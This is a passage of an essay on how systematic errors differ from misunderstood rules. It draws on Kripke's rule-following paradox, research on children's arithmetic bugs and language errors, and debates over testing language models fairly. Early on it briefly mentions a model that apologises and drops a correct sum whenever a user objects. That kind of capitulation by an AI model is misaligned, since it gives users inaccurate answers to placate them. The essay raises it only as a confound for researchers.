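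Smith's dispositions conflict in a similar way. While working out 19 + 19, she adds 9 and 9 and gets 18, though the no-carry function gives 8. She answers 40 to 20 + 20, and she may well agree that 19 + 19 must be 2 less. She writes 00 for 50 + 50, but she would deny that 50 chairs and 50 more make no chairs. If Smith has all these dispositions, addition fits them as a whole better than the no-carry function does, so her answer of 28 to 19 + 19 is a mistake even though she gives it every time.

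We can't reach this result by counting answers, because Smith gets most two-digit sums wrong and the no-carry function fits more of her answers than addition does. Jackman gives more weight to central beliefs than to peripheral ones, and he has proposed measuring centrality by whether the person would revise the belief if she were aware of all the conflicts. Suppose the teacher shows Smith that she wrote 28 but counted 38 chairs. If Smith says that she must have done the sum wrong, her disposition to write 28 has given way. If she insists that 28 is the right answer and that "+" has nothing to do with counting chairs, the no-carry reading becomes much more plausible.

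Berg objects to accounts that appeal to what a person would say with more information. Suppose someone thinks cows look like horses and calls both animals "cows". If his dispositions already make the word mean *horse or cow*, it would be irrational for him to change his mind when he learns what cows look like. A holist can reply that his readiness to change his mind was itself one of his dispositions, so his dispositions never made the word mean *horse or cow*. Appealing to a person who is aware of every conflict raises a harder problem. She has to resolve the conflicts somehow, and if we require her to resolve them *correctly*, we are again assuming what she means. Jackman does not offer a finished theory and argues that he doesn't need one to answer the sceptic.

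Checks are good evidence only if they are independent of the error. Smith could test her answer of 28 for 19 + 19 by subtracting 19 from 28. Anyone who subtracts properly gets 9 and sees that something has gone wrong. But if Smith also forgets to adjust the next column when she borrows, she takes 9 from 18 to get 9, then 1 from 2 to get 1, and her result of 19 seems to confirm the wrong answer. Counting chairs is a better test because it doesn't use columns.

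With a language model, the experimenter also has to check whether the model gives up only its wrong answers. A model that apologises and changes its answer whenever a user objects will abandon a right sum as readily as a wrong one. A model's corrections are evidence that it follows the rule for addition only if it withdraws wrong sums and keeps right ones when users challenge both.

### Understanding as many abilities

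In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that many mental dispositions show themselves in indefinitely many ways. To portray one character's pride, Jane Austen had to describe what she did, said, thought and felt in many kinds of situations. Skills are similar. One bullseye does not show whether a man can shoot or was lucky, so we also look at his later shots, his past record, the excuses he makes and the advice he gives his neighbor. Ryle also thought that someone who acts intelligently, rather than from mere habit, is ready to notice and correct lapses.

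This suggests reading a systematic error alongside the person's other responses. If a marksman's shots keep landing to the left, but he notices the pattern and adjusts his aim, the pattern is evidence about his rifle or his grip, and his other responses show that he knows what he is trying to hit. Smith's answer of 28 is likewise one part of her behaviour with "+", along with her checking, correcting and explaining. Ryle's view leaves room for the recurrent error, but gives no formula for weighing it against the rest of her behaviour.

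The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes a similar view of belief. In *Why I Evince No Worry about Super-Spartans* (2017), he says that to believe there is beer in the fridge is just to have a particular suite of dispositions, all else being equal, such as going to the fridge when you want a beer, saying yes when someone asks whether there is any, and feeling surprised if you find none. His "In-Between Believing" (2001) argues that people often have only part of such a suite. Someone who is gradually forgetting an old acquaintance's surname may be unable to produce it but still able to pick it out of a list. It would be misleading to say simply that he knows the name or that he doesn't.

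A person partly grasps a concept if she has some but not all of the dispositions that go with understanding it. The man who mixes up elms and beeches knows that elms are trees and that they differ from beeches, but he can't pick one out. Smith can combine piles of objects and add small numbers, but she can't do a written sum that needs a carry. Once we know this, a list of what she can and cannot do may be the best answer to whether she really understands addition.

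Partial grasp does not solve Kripke's problem, though. To say that Smith partly grasps addition, we have to measure her against addition rather than the no-carry function, even though her written answers match the no-carry function perfectly. Schwitzgebel's account of belief presupposes this choice, because it starts from a belief with a definite content. "Partial grasp" can also become an empty label for any mixture of right and wrong answers. It is informative only if we say which dispositions are present and which are missing, and can predict new answers from that list.

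Schwitzgebel's suites include conscious experiences, such as picturing the beer. Nobody has established whether language models have experiences, so on his view a model could be an in-between case even if it behaved exactly like a believer. Experience seems less important for addition, and an experimenter can learn a good deal from a model's behavior alone, such as whether it solves word problems as well as written sums and whether it can find errors in someone else's working.

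### Natural functions and regular continuations

In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), David Lewis endorsed the obvious reply to the sceptic, that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while quadding means doing something different. He defended it by arguing that some properties are objectively more natural than others. Green things resemble one another in a way that things which are "green before a certain date and blue after it" do not. Addition is not perfectly natural, but "quadding is worse by a disjunction", because its definition needs an "or". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis held that the best interpretation of a speaker assigns the most natural meanings that fit the facts about how she uses words.

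This deals with quus, but Smith's rule is harder to dismiss because it treats every column alike and has no arbitrary cut-off at 57. The best argument that it is less natural than addition is that its results depend on how we write the numbers, while their sum does not. Without carrying, 19 + 19 gives 28 in decimal. In binary, 19 is 10011, and adding it to itself without carrying gives 0.

Even if addition is more natural, Lewis's principle helps Smith only if naturalness can outweigh a poor fit. If the principle chooses only among functions that fit *all* her written answers, it excludes addition, which doesn't fit them. A more generous version would let a large gain in naturalness make up for some misfit. Then 28 could be a mistake, but the theory would need a rule for how much misfit to allow.

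Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness can apply both to the properties that figure in scientific laws and to mathematical functions. Other critics object that Lewis ignores the speaker, since naturalness cannot guide someone who has never thought about it. Reiland agrees that naturalness can't guide anyone's use of words, but he thinks Lewis mainly wanted to explain how thoughts get their content, and a mind does not need guidance to have thoughts.

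In a 2023 book, James Shaw defends a version of the same reply without Lewis's metaphysics, appealing to our ordinary ideas of what is regular and uniform. He argues that we mean addition because it is "the most regular and uniform continuation of the clearly good applications we make". This leaves room for mistakes, since a person's other applications can depart from that continuation. Whether Smith means addition on this account depends on which of Smith's applications are clearly good. If they include 12 + 34 = 46 but not 19 + 19 = 28, addition is a natural way to continue. But someone who thinks that Smith means the no-carry function will say that 28 is clearly good too, so Shaw's proposal works best when we already agree about the simple cases.

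### Correction by other people

The position Kripke develops on Wittgenstein's behalf gives up the search for a fact about Smith alone. Kripke may not have accepted it himself, and Reinikainen (2024) argues in *Kripke against Kripkenstein* that he rejected it. The position is that an isolated person has only her inclinations, and whatever she is inclined to say will seem right to her. In a community, other people can compare her answers with theirs and correct her. Such correction is useful because we rely on one another's answers. Someone who asks a grocer for five apples needs the grocer to count as she does.

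This account gives the usual verdict on Smith more easily than the others do. Her answer is wrong because the people who taught her "+", and who treat her as someone who uses it, answer 38. She does not have to notice the mistake or be disposed to correct it.

But communities have dispositions to make mistakes too. On a dark enough night, everyone might take a certain cow for a horse, and Boghossian used a case of this kind against community views. If agreement makes an answer correct, everyone would then be right to call the cow a horse. A defender could appeal to what the community would say in daylight, but would then face the difficulty about suitable conditions again.

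The view may also be incoherent. The sceptic can ask what makes the community follow its rule for saying that someone means addition, rather than a quus-like variant of that rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument, by Boghossian and others, that any such position relies on facts about rules that it denies.

Guardo's *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* (2025) accepts that nothing makes the use of a word correct or incorrect, and argues that communication is still possible. He proposes treating meaning as agreement in dispositions or, for someone who lives alone, as stability of dispositions. On this view, Smith's answer of 28 differs from other people's answers but is not wrong in any further sense. That may be enough for buying apples, but it gives up the idea that she has failed by her own standard.

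### Whether language models stand outside the practice

*Asymmetric Communication* applies the social view to language models and concludes that they do not follow rules, however good their answers are. The argument uses Robert Brandom's idea that speakers keep score of one another's commitments. Someone who asserts that 19 + 19 is 38 takes on a commitment. If others challenge it and she cannot defend it, she loses her entitlement to it and bears the consequences. People score a language model's sentences in this way, but on this account the model does no scoring and takes on no commitments, so all the standards of correctness come from people.

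Training at first appears to be a counterexample, because developers use it to correct models on an enormous scale. It changes the weights so that outputs that scored badly become less likely, and in the later stages people or automatic checkers often do the scoring. Users also correct models, and a model may respond by finding and explaining its mistake. Models correct people too, for instance when reviewing a programmer's code.

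The first stage of training differs from a teacher's correction because it pushes the model towards the text it is given, whether or not that text is right. A page that says "19 + 19 = 28" pushes it towards 28. Later training against checked answers does push it towards the right sum. A correction in conversation usually affects only the rest of that conversation, unless the developers store it or use it in training. A model may therefore correct a mistake in one conversation and repeat it in the next, though Smith could do the same if she forgot each lesson overnight.

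However, the paper's condition requires more than correction. Assessment must be *reciprocal*, meaning that the participant bears the consequences of losing its entitlements, and good behaviour can't show that a system has this standing. Defenders of the paper could therefore say that training changes a model as tuning changes a piano, without holding the model responsible for anything. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems this standing.

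This defence makes the condition very demanding for human learners. Wittgenstein's teacher marks her pupil's work, he tries again, and for a long time the correction goes mostly one way. If he can follow a rule badly at that stage, full reciprocity cannot be necessary. If he can't, then most of what we call children's mistakes in arithmetic are not failures to follow a rule. One could say that the pupil counts as following a rule because he is becoming a full participant. This distinguishes him from most present-day models, but it concerns his future rather than how he produced his answer.

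The argument does not distinguish a model that never carries in arithmetic from one that guesses. An experimenter can use the community's standard to mark the answers wrong, but she still needs the thinner notion of having a rule to ask why the model gave them.

### Meaning without reduction

Non-reductionists think that people do mean addition by "+", but that we cannot explain this fact in terms that leave out meaning and understanding, so it was a mistake to look for something more basic that makes up meaning. John McDowell, one of them, argues that the paradox depends on assuming that we must always interpret a rule before we can follow it. Without that assumption, he thinks, the sceptic's question loses its force.

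Kripke called it desperate to treat meaning as a primitive state, because this leaves the state mysterious and doesn't explain how a finite mind could be in a state that covers infinitely many cases. Non-reductionists reply that he never showed that meaning must reduce to something else. Some also say what meaning involves. Claudine Verheggen argues that a person can have a language only if she has interacted with someone else and with things in a world they share, because otherwise she could not be aware that she might be mistaken. Alexander Miller holds that to mean something by a word is to intend to use it in accordance with the relevant standard.

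Ginsborg takes a position between the two camps. She holds that a person means something by a word if the person is disposed to apply it in certain ways and takes these applications to be appropriate, an attitude that Ginsborg does not try to reduce. Critics reply that a pattern of responses fits more than one meaning, even with this attitude added. Smith's case adds a further complication, because she takes 28 to be appropriate when she writes it but may stop doing so once she has counted the chairs.

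Miller's view already allows for systematic mistakes. Smith intends to add but regularly fails, just as someone can intend to sing in tune but always sing flat. The account provides no way to find out whether she has that intention. A teacher who is unsure has to look at her answers, how she checks them and how she reacts to correction, whatever his theory of meaning.

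## How slips are told from wrong rules in human learners

Corder (1967), in *The Significance of Learner's Errors*, gave language teachers a way to interpret what their pupils got wrong by distinguishing mistakes from errors. A *mistake* is a chance failure of performance. Adults make mistakes all the time in their own language, when they are tired or upset or lose track of a sentence, and they usually notice and correct them at once. An *error* is systematic and comes from the rules the learner has at the time, which Corder called the learner's transitional competence.

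Corder thought that a learner always speaks by some definite system, even if it is not yet the system of the language she is learning. When a two-year-old says "This mummy chair", adults take it as a sign of how far his grammar has developed, not as a mistake. Corder also thought that we can learn more from errors than from correct sentences. A child who says "I saw him" may be repeating something he has heard, but he is unlikely to have heard "I seed him" from an adult, so he probably built it with a rule. This is the strongest case for reading a systematic error as a misunderstanding, because the error is evidence that the learner has a rule that differs from the language's own.

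The weak point is the inference that a systematic error reflects the learner's competence. Corder quotes the psychologist George Miller, "It would be meaningless to state rules for making mistakes", and expects failures of performance to have no pattern. But Chomsky had already allowed that people can make characteristic errors in applying what they know. Corder also admits that it is hard to tell whether a learner has made a mistake or an error, and he gives no procedure for telling them apart.

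One of Corder's examples shows how hard it is to tell a slip from a wrong rule. A mother asks whether Billy had his egg cut up for him, and her child answers, "Yes, I showeds him." She says, "You what?" and he changes the verb to "showed". He then says, "I seed him", she replies, "Ah, you saw him", and he agrees, repeating "saw". Corder suggests that the child was testing hypotheses about verb endings, the meanings of "show" and "see", and the past tense of "see". However, the child corrected "showeds" to "showed" knowing only that something was wrong, which is how adults correct a slip of the tongue. His change to "saw" is weaker evidence that he already knew the right form, because his mother had just said it.

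### Bugs in subtraction

Errors in written arithmetic are easier to diagnose than errors in speech, because a rule for arithmetic predicts every digit. In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton borrowed the word *bug* from programming to describe a small change to the correct procedure, such as a missing step, that reproduces a pupil's wrong answers. According to Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, saying that a pupil has a certain bug predicts both which problems she will get wrong and what she will write. Saying that she is weak at borrowing predicts only which problems she will get wrong.

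The most common bug is called Smaller-From-Larger. Like Smith, who never carries, the pupil never borrows. In each column she subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top. Given 52 − 17, she works out 7 − 2 = 5 and 5 − 1 = 4 and writes 45 instead of 35. Given 304 − 128, she gets 8 − 4 = 4, 2 − 0 = 2 and 3 − 1 = 2, so she writes 224 instead of 176.

The answer 45 does not show that she has this bug, because a pupil with Borrow-No-Decrement would also write 45. That pupil adds ten to the top digit when she needs to but never takes one from the next column, so she works out 12 − 7 = 5 and 5 − 1 = 4. The two bugs give the same digit in any column where the bottom digit is 5 more than the top one. Two other common bugs appear only when there is a zero to borrow from. With Stops-Borrow-At-Zero, the pupil adds the ten but takes nothing from the zero or from the digit to its left.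 With Borrow-Across-Zero, she skips the zero and takes one from the digit to its left, and may have to borrow from that digit again when she reaches the zero's column.

| Procedure | 52 − 17 | 81 − 38 | 304 − 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 35 | 43 | 176 |
| Smaller-From-Larger | 45 | 57 | 224 |
| Borrow-No-Decrement | 45 | 53 | 286 |
| Stops-Borrow-At-Zero | 35 | 43 | 186 |
| Borrow-Across-Zero | 35 | 43 | 86 |

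Of the three problems, only 304 − 128 separates all five. A teacher who set only problems like the other two would miss the bugs that involve zeros.

Burton wrote a program, Debuggy, that looks for the bug or combination of bugs that best fits a pupil's test. *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1983) reports its results on 1,147 test papers. Debuggy found bugs in 375 of them, about a third, and in 103 of these the only bug was Smaller-From-Larger. Of the 134 different bugs or combinations it found, 99 fitted only one paper each. In the larger of the two samples that VanLehn pooled, Debuggy attributed the errors on 20% of papers to slips alone, and more than a third of papers had errors it could not analyse.

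Other estimates vary with what the researchers counted. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* says that programs of this kind failed to diagnose about half of the children. *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics* describes a later system that reproduced 86% of the answers with clear systematic mistakes in data from about 300 pupils. That percentage excludes wrong answers without a clear pattern, so it does not measure how many errors are systematic.

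The 103 papers with one simple bug are better evidence than the 99 one-off diagnoses. Debuggy could combine about a hundred bugs and attribute leftover errors to slips, so it had many ways to fit a twenty-question test. Analysts can also miss a real pattern. VanLehn and two others had examined the papers and were confident that few bugs remained to be found. His computer model of learning then led him to add 44 more bugs to Debuggy's list, and six of them turned up in the old papers, two of them seven times each.

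### What pupils do when they are stuck

Brown and VanLehn's theory suggests that many bugs come from gaps in a pupil's knowledge, although they described bugs as "complex, intentional actions reflecting mistaken beliefs about the skill". Suppose a pupil who has not learned to borrow tries to work out 52 − 17. She can't take 7 from 2, but she wants to finish, so she improvises. Brown and VanLehn call the point where she gets stuck an *impasse* and her improvisation a *repair*. She might take 2 from 7 instead and write 45. She might count back from 2, stop when she runs out of numbers, and write 40. She might also leave a gap next to the 4, or give up on the problem. An observer would record four different bugs, though they all come from the same gap in her knowledge.

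A pupil who swaps the digits when she gets stuck on a column need not believe that 2 − 7 is 5. She has part of the right rule and nothing that covers this case. This is closest to the no-rule reading, but only for the columns where she gets stuck, even if she repairs them the same way throughout a test. Another pupil might believe that subtracting in a column means finding the difference between the digits in either order, because the order never mattered when he added. Both pupils write 224 for 304 − 128.

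A pupil who improvises when she gets stuck may choose a different repair the next day, so that one systematic error, or bug, seems to turn into another. Brown and VanLehn predicted that bugs would change in this way, and only into other repairs of the same impasse, the point where the pupil gets stuck. VanLehn says they made this prediction before anyone had observed such changes. He later compared 67 pupils' answers to closely matched tests on two consecutive days, with no teaching in between. On both days, 35 of them used the correct procedure, nearly all with a few slips. Of the other 32, only 3 kept the same bugs and changed only their slips, 12 got stuck in the same places but made different repairs, and 13 had impasses that appeared or disappeared overnight. VanLehn could not analyse the remaining 4.

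These results make it hard to infer a rule from a single test. In the thin sense, having a rule means having a *lasting* state that produces the answers, and most of these pupils' faulty procedures did not last unchanged until the next day. However, Brown and VanLehn had found some pupils with the same bug several months apart. The 13 pupils are also a problem for repair theory, because a gap in what someone knows should not close overnight and open again. The theory also explained only a minority of bugs. The 1980 version generated 21 of the 89 bugs then on record, and VanLehn's later version generated 25 of 76. By then he was warning that bugs are "only a notation for systematic errors and not an explanation".

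Always-Borrow-Left looks much more like a misunderstanding. Every subtraction curriculum that VanLehn knew of introduced borrowing with two-column problems, where the column next to the units is also the leftmost one. A pupil who concludes that she should always borrow from the leftmost column gets all of these problems right. On 365 − 109, she borrows from the 3 and writes 166 instead of 256. Like Wittgenstein's pupil at 1000, she has continued from her examples in a way that fits them all. VanLehn found six pupils with this bug.

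The two-column examples also fit the rule "always take one from the tens column", which fails when the pupil has to borrow for the tens column itself. VanLehn had never seen a pupil follow this rule, and experienced diagnosticians told him that nobody would. A teacher can therefore concentrate on the rules that children do pick up, which she knows from long experience, even though Kripke's sceptic may propose any rule that fits the examples. Her experience with children may not show which rules another kind of learner would pick up.

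### Knowing "went" and saying "goed"

Children who say "seed" or "goed" are adding the regular ending to an irregular verb, which linguists call overregularisation. A child whose rule was to add "-ed" to every verb would say "goed" every time. Gary Marcus, Steven Pinker and colleagues checked this in *Overregularization in Language Acquisition* (1992). They examined 11,521 past-tense forms of irregular verbs from the everyday speech of 83 children and found a median overregularisation rate of only 2.5%. Children who said "goed" usually also said "went".

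Marcus and colleagues propose that a child who says "goed" has memorised "went" and also has a rule that can add "-ed" to any verb. Retrieving "went" blocks the rule, but when she fails to retrieve it, she applies the rule and says "goed". On this account, children should make fewer errors on verbs whose past tense they have heard more often, and Marcus and colleagues found that children did overregularise a verb less if their parents used its irregular past tense more. The account also explains why children begin with a period of correct use. Before a child has the rule, she says "go" when she fails to retrieve "went". She starts saying "goed" only once she has begun to mark the past tense of regular verbs reliably.

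If Marcus and colleagues are right, "goed" is a counterexample to Corder's view that systematic errors reveal competence and unsystematic ones do not. The error is systematic, since we can predict which verbs are at risk and what the child will say instead, but it is an execution failure by a child who knows the correct form. The low median error rate does not rule out misunderstandings altogether. It pools many verbs and long periods, so a child could say "goed" most of the time for a few weeks without changing it much.

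### Slips that follow a habit

Psychologists who study adult error use the word "mistake" in nearly the opposite way from Corder. For Donald Norman, a *slip* is an action the person did not intend, while a *mistake* is an action that follows from a wrong intention. In *Human Error* (1990), James Reason similarly distinguishes failures to carry out a plan from faults in the plan itself. Corder's mistakes are therefore slips in Norman's terms, and Corder's errors are closer to what Norman calls mistakes.

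Slips in this sense can be systematic. Norman described capture errors, in which a strong habit takes over from a less familiar action that starts in the same way. For example, someone who means to stop at a shop on the way home might miss the turning and drive straight home. Both the point where he goes wrong and the place he ends up are predictable. He might do this every evening for a week and still know where the shop is and that he meant to go there. Similarly, a pupil who has just done two pages of addition may go on adding when the signs change to minus. Her answers fit the rule "add", but that doesn't show that she thinks "−" means plus. The teacher could check by mixing the two kinds of problem or asking her what the sign means.

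### Six tests and what they can settle

The most informative test is whether a wrong rule predicts the learner's wrong answers to problems that weren't used to identify the rule. VanLehn's example is a pupil with Borrow-Across-Zero, who should answer 98 to 305 − 117, where the correct answer is 188, but should get 315 − 117 right. If her answers match the rule's predictions on a series of new problems, the match is unlikely to be due to chance. But her answers would be the same whether she believed in the rule, improvised it or fell into it by habit. If the prediction fails, she may be following some other rule that nobody has thought of.

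Giving learners the same problems again helps to separate scattered slips from errors with a steadier cause, but it does not identify the cause. A capture error, in which a habit displaces the intended action, can recur as reliably as a misunderstanding, and a learner who improvises a procedure may use a different one the next day. One repetition is also too few for an intermittent error. A child who says "went" one day and "goed" the next may have the same grammar on both days, so an experimenter has to estimate how often she says each.

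If a learner notices and corrects an error with little help, that is good evidence that it was a slip. *Errors and second language acquisition*, a guide for language tutors, recommends a classification by Carl James that defines slips as errors students can readily find and correct themselves when they check their work. Asking "You what?" is a better test than prompting with "you saw him", because it does not supply the correct form. Failure to notice an error is weaker evidence of a misunderstanding, since the learner may check carelessly or repeat the faulty method.

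More time should reduce slips but do little to correct a wrong rule. It may also help a pupil who is stuck to invent a better repair. Brown and VanLehn proposed looking at when a pupil pauses. A pupil who is improvising should pause where she gets stuck, while one who confidently follows a wrong rule has no reason to. The researchers built equipment to time pupils as they worked, but they expected pauses for other reasons too, such as counting on fingers.

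Improvement after instruction is harder to interpret. If a pupil starts borrowing correctly when the teacher says only "check the second column", she probably knew how. If she needs a full lesson, the lesson may have taught her the rule, so her later success does not show that she already knew it. A quick correction does not always mean that the error was a slip, either. A single three-column example might correct Always-Borrow-Left, even though the pupil had been following a wrong rule.

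The teacher can also check whether the pupil uses the concept correctly elsewhere. VanLehn thought that most young pupils have only a dim idea of why the subtraction procedure works. He compares them to a novice cook who can follow a gravy recipe but doesn't know that the flour is there to thicken it, so she can't work out what went wrong when the gravy comes out lumpy. Langley, Wogulis and Ohlsson (1989), in *Rules and Principles in Cognitive Diagnosis*, likewise separate bugs in a procedure from misconceptions, which they suggest treating as violations of the principles behind the task. A pupil who writes 45 for 52 − 17 may know that taking 17 sweets from 52 leaves fewer than 40. That doesn't show that she was following the right rule on paper, because she may understand subtraction and still have a wrong rule for doing it in columns. Whether she "has" subtraction then depends on whether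 we mean the understanding or the column procedure.

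## Errors caused by how a model is tested

A language model's score often changes when experimenters reword a question, present the problem in a different form or give the model more time to work on it. Millière and Rathkopf argue that poor performance often comes from *auxiliary factors*, which lower performance but aren't part of the competence being tested. They think researchers overlook these factors when they give models less help than they give people on the same task, or when they build a task from steps that are trivial for people but not for models.

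Millière and Rathkopf, who define competence by fair testing conditions, consider conditions fair when auxiliary factors don't impede the mechanisms behind the competence. They also exclude lucky conditions, such as a test whose right answers happen to be very common tokens. A fair test can still be hard. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, describe a test with fewer extra demands as purer rather than more lenient. For example, larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, whereas putting the same sums into stories changes what else the test demands.

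Some auxiliary factors are extra demands that the task makes, and others are limits on how much computation the model can do before it answers. (Millière and Rathkopf also discuss interference between circuits inside a network.)

### Asking about grammar

An experimenter can test whether a model distinguishes "Every child has studied" from "Every child have studied" either by asking it which is the better English sentence or by checking which one it gives the higher probability. Only the first method requires the model to interpret a question and express its preference as "1" or "2".

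Millière and Rathkopf credit this example to Hu and Frank, but it comes from an earlier paper, Hu and Levy's *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023). Hu and Levy tested six models, three of Google's Flan-T5 models and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. In four experiments on word prediction, plausibility and grammar, measuring the models' probabilities nearly always gave better results than any of three ways of asking the models. The models that beat chance on grammar did better when the question showed them two sentences together than when they judged each one separately.

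Hu and Frank repeated the comparison with a different question on 13 open models, which had between 1 and 70 billion weights. The models again did better when tested by their probabilities than by questions. The gap tended to be smaller in larger models, though for grammar the trend was only just statistically significant and two families of models hardly showed it. Hu and Frank had expected this pattern from research on children, who often fail a task because of its extra demands and overcome them as they grow. Infants of six to nine months, for example, look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the name. All 13 models had learned only to predict text, with no later training in answering questions, so their trouble with questions is not very surprising. Current chatbots have had a great deal of such training, so the size of the gap in 2024 is a poor guide to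 its size in chatbots.

The same issue underlies a dispute over whether models know basic grammar. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, reported that three models performed nearly at chance on some judgments about language, and that their answers were unstable and leaned towards "yes". Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, compared probabilities instead of asking for judgments, and replied that models do agree with people. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the apparent failures were an artefact of the questions.

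A bias towards answering "yes" can hide what a model knows. Suppose a model says "yes" to a grammatical sentence 90% of the time and to an ungrammatical one 70% of the time. It accepts most ungrammatical sentences, but its answers still depend on whether a sentence is grammatical.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes two objections by Dentella, Leivada and their co-workers to the use of probabilities in testing models. The first is that researchers can't measure equivalent probabilities in people, so the models' probabilities aren't directly comparable with human judgments. The second is that grammaticality depends on whether a sentence breaks a rule, not on which of two sentences is better. Millière answers that comparing two nearly identical sentences does show whether a model is sensitive to the feature that differs, and that the strength of the model's preference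 can match human judgments.

The second objection seems partly right. A speaker of English can reject "Every child have studied" without seeing the correct version. A model that always gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability may have no way to do this, because a sentence's probability also depends on its length and on how common its words are. Comparing probabilities therefore shows that a model tracks a grammatical distinction, but not that it can apply the concept *grammatical* to a sentence on its own, as it would need to do to check grammar.

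A test with low demands can also overstate what a model knows, since the model might prefer the right sentence only because its words often occur together. Millière describes how Kristina Gulordava and colleagues controlled for this in 2018 by replacing the content words in their test sentences with random words of the same grammatical form. The resulting sentences were nonsense but still grammatical, like Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The networks they tested were only slightly less accurate on these sentences, which suggests that the networks had learned something about grammar itself.

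### Verbs inside nested clauses

The sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red" has one subject and verb, "man" and "holds", between another subject and its verb, "keys" and "are". In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested whether four versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave the correct form of each verb a higher probability than the wrong one. Without the words "near the cabinet", the largest version made almost no errors. With those words added, all four versions did worse than chance on the inner verb in one condition, where "man" was singular and the other two nouns were plural. After "The keys that the man near the cabinets", the models tended to give "hold" a higher probability than "holds".

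A model that does worse than chance is not simply guessing. GPT-2's errors fit a bias towards plural verbs better than a rule of making each verb agree with the nearest noun. The nearest-noun rule should also produce the wrong verb after "The key that the men near the cabinet", but the GPT-2 models did not fall below chance there. They also made more errors in general when the correct verb was singular.

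Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models fell short in processing nested structure. The study compared probabilities, so the demands of answering a question could not explain the models' errors. But Andrew Lampinen found that the people in the study had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the test sentences. In 2023 Lampinen gave Chinchilla, a model from DeepMind, several example sentences before each test sentence. Millière reports that Chinchilla then did better than people even in the hardest conditions. Lampinen also reanalysed the human results and found that people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they met the difficult structures, even after training.

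Chinchilla was much larger than GPT-2, so the examples might not explain the difference in their results. But GPT-3 was even larger and did no better than chance on the hard condition in a public benchmark, which suggests that size alone was not enough.

It is harder to tell whether the examples reminded the model of a rule or taught it one. A few sentences can't cover all the rules of English agreement, so Chinchilla must have learned most of what it needed in training. The examples might still have taught it a shortcut for sentences with that structure. This seems less likely because, as Millière and Rathkopf report, models also did well on sentences with deeper nesting than any tested on people.

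Hu and Levy suggested that, if we distinguish competence from performance in language models, competence could be the information in a model's probabilities for isolated sentences, and performance could be its behaviour when prompted. Lampinen's result complicates this proposal, because the probabilities for isolated sentences favoured the wrong verb, yet a few examples were enough for a model to get such verbs right. Measuring probabilities therefore removes one auxiliary demand but doesn't guarantee a fair test.

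### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

A letter-string analogy might ask how to change MNO in the same way that ABC changes to ABE. The last letter moves two places along the alphabet, so the answer is MNQ. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that language models matched or beat the average person on problems like this. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave models similar problems that used a reordered alphabet, which they included with each problem, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy.

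Suppose the new alphabet begins X L K W B F M T N R. If XLK changes to XLB, the last letter has again moved two places, so BFM should change to BFN. Webb and colleagues replied in 2024 that solving such a problem requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which models of the time could not do reliably without a tool, such as one that runs code. A model could therefore identify the analogy and still give the wrong letter. People also have to keep track of positions, but they find this easy with the list in front of them.

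The reply is plausible, but it depends on what we include in the competence. Millière and Rathkopf treat a demand as auxiliary if it is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. They also suggest asking whether the cause of the failure is among the parts and operations that explain success. Counting is independent of analogical reasoning in general, since many analogies involve no counting. But solving this particular analogy requires moving the right number of places, so counting seems less like an auxiliary demand on the second criterion.

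An experimenter could learn more from the wrong answers. In the example above, a model that works out the two-place move but miscounts by one should write BFT or BFR. A model that reverts to the ordinary alphabet for the last step should write BFO. There is no reason to expect any of these answers from a model that has missed the analogy. The experimenter could also number the letters in the list, which would make counting easier without giving away the analogy. Webb and colleagues' explanation would look much better if the errors then disappeared, and Lewis and Mitchell's would if they remained.

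### Too little computation

When a model answers directly, it can do only a fixed amount of computation before it produces each token. Theoretical work by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal shows that this limit prevents transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, from solving many problems that require a long series of steps. A chain of thought loosens the limit because each extra token allows more computation. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to reason at length can also answer difficult mathematics and science questions more accurately when they are allowed more tokens for reasoning.

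Millière and Rathkopf conclude that it would be premature to infer incompetence from failures on a small budget. This seems right, within limits. Merrill and Sabharwal's result concerns problems that can grow without limit, so it can't by itself explain a wrong answer to a short problem. Success with a chain of thought also doesn't show that the model was attempting the same procedure when it answered directly. It might apply a rule step by step when it writes out its working, but otherwise answer based on the problem's resemblance to familiar examples.

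A chain of thought also requires the model to put its working into words. In 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues avoided this with a network that passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. An experimenter can choose the number of passes without changing the weights or the question. Geiping and colleagues found that more passes improved the network's results on reasoning tests.

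Millière and Rathkopf ran this network on a few sentences with a missing word. In one, someone making small lamps out of glow sticks and mason jars has to buy larger jars because the missing item was too big. The network preferred "jars" after only a few passes, but with more passes it preferred "glow sticks", the correct answer. Because there were only two options, one switch illustrates the effect but isn't strong evidence for it. The improvement Geiping and colleagues found over whole tests is more persuasive.

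Extra passes run the network for longer without changing its weights. Boghossian's objection that Jones would need a different brain to add the largest numbers therefore does not apply, because the extra passes are more like giving Jones another minute to think.

### How much a failure counts against competence

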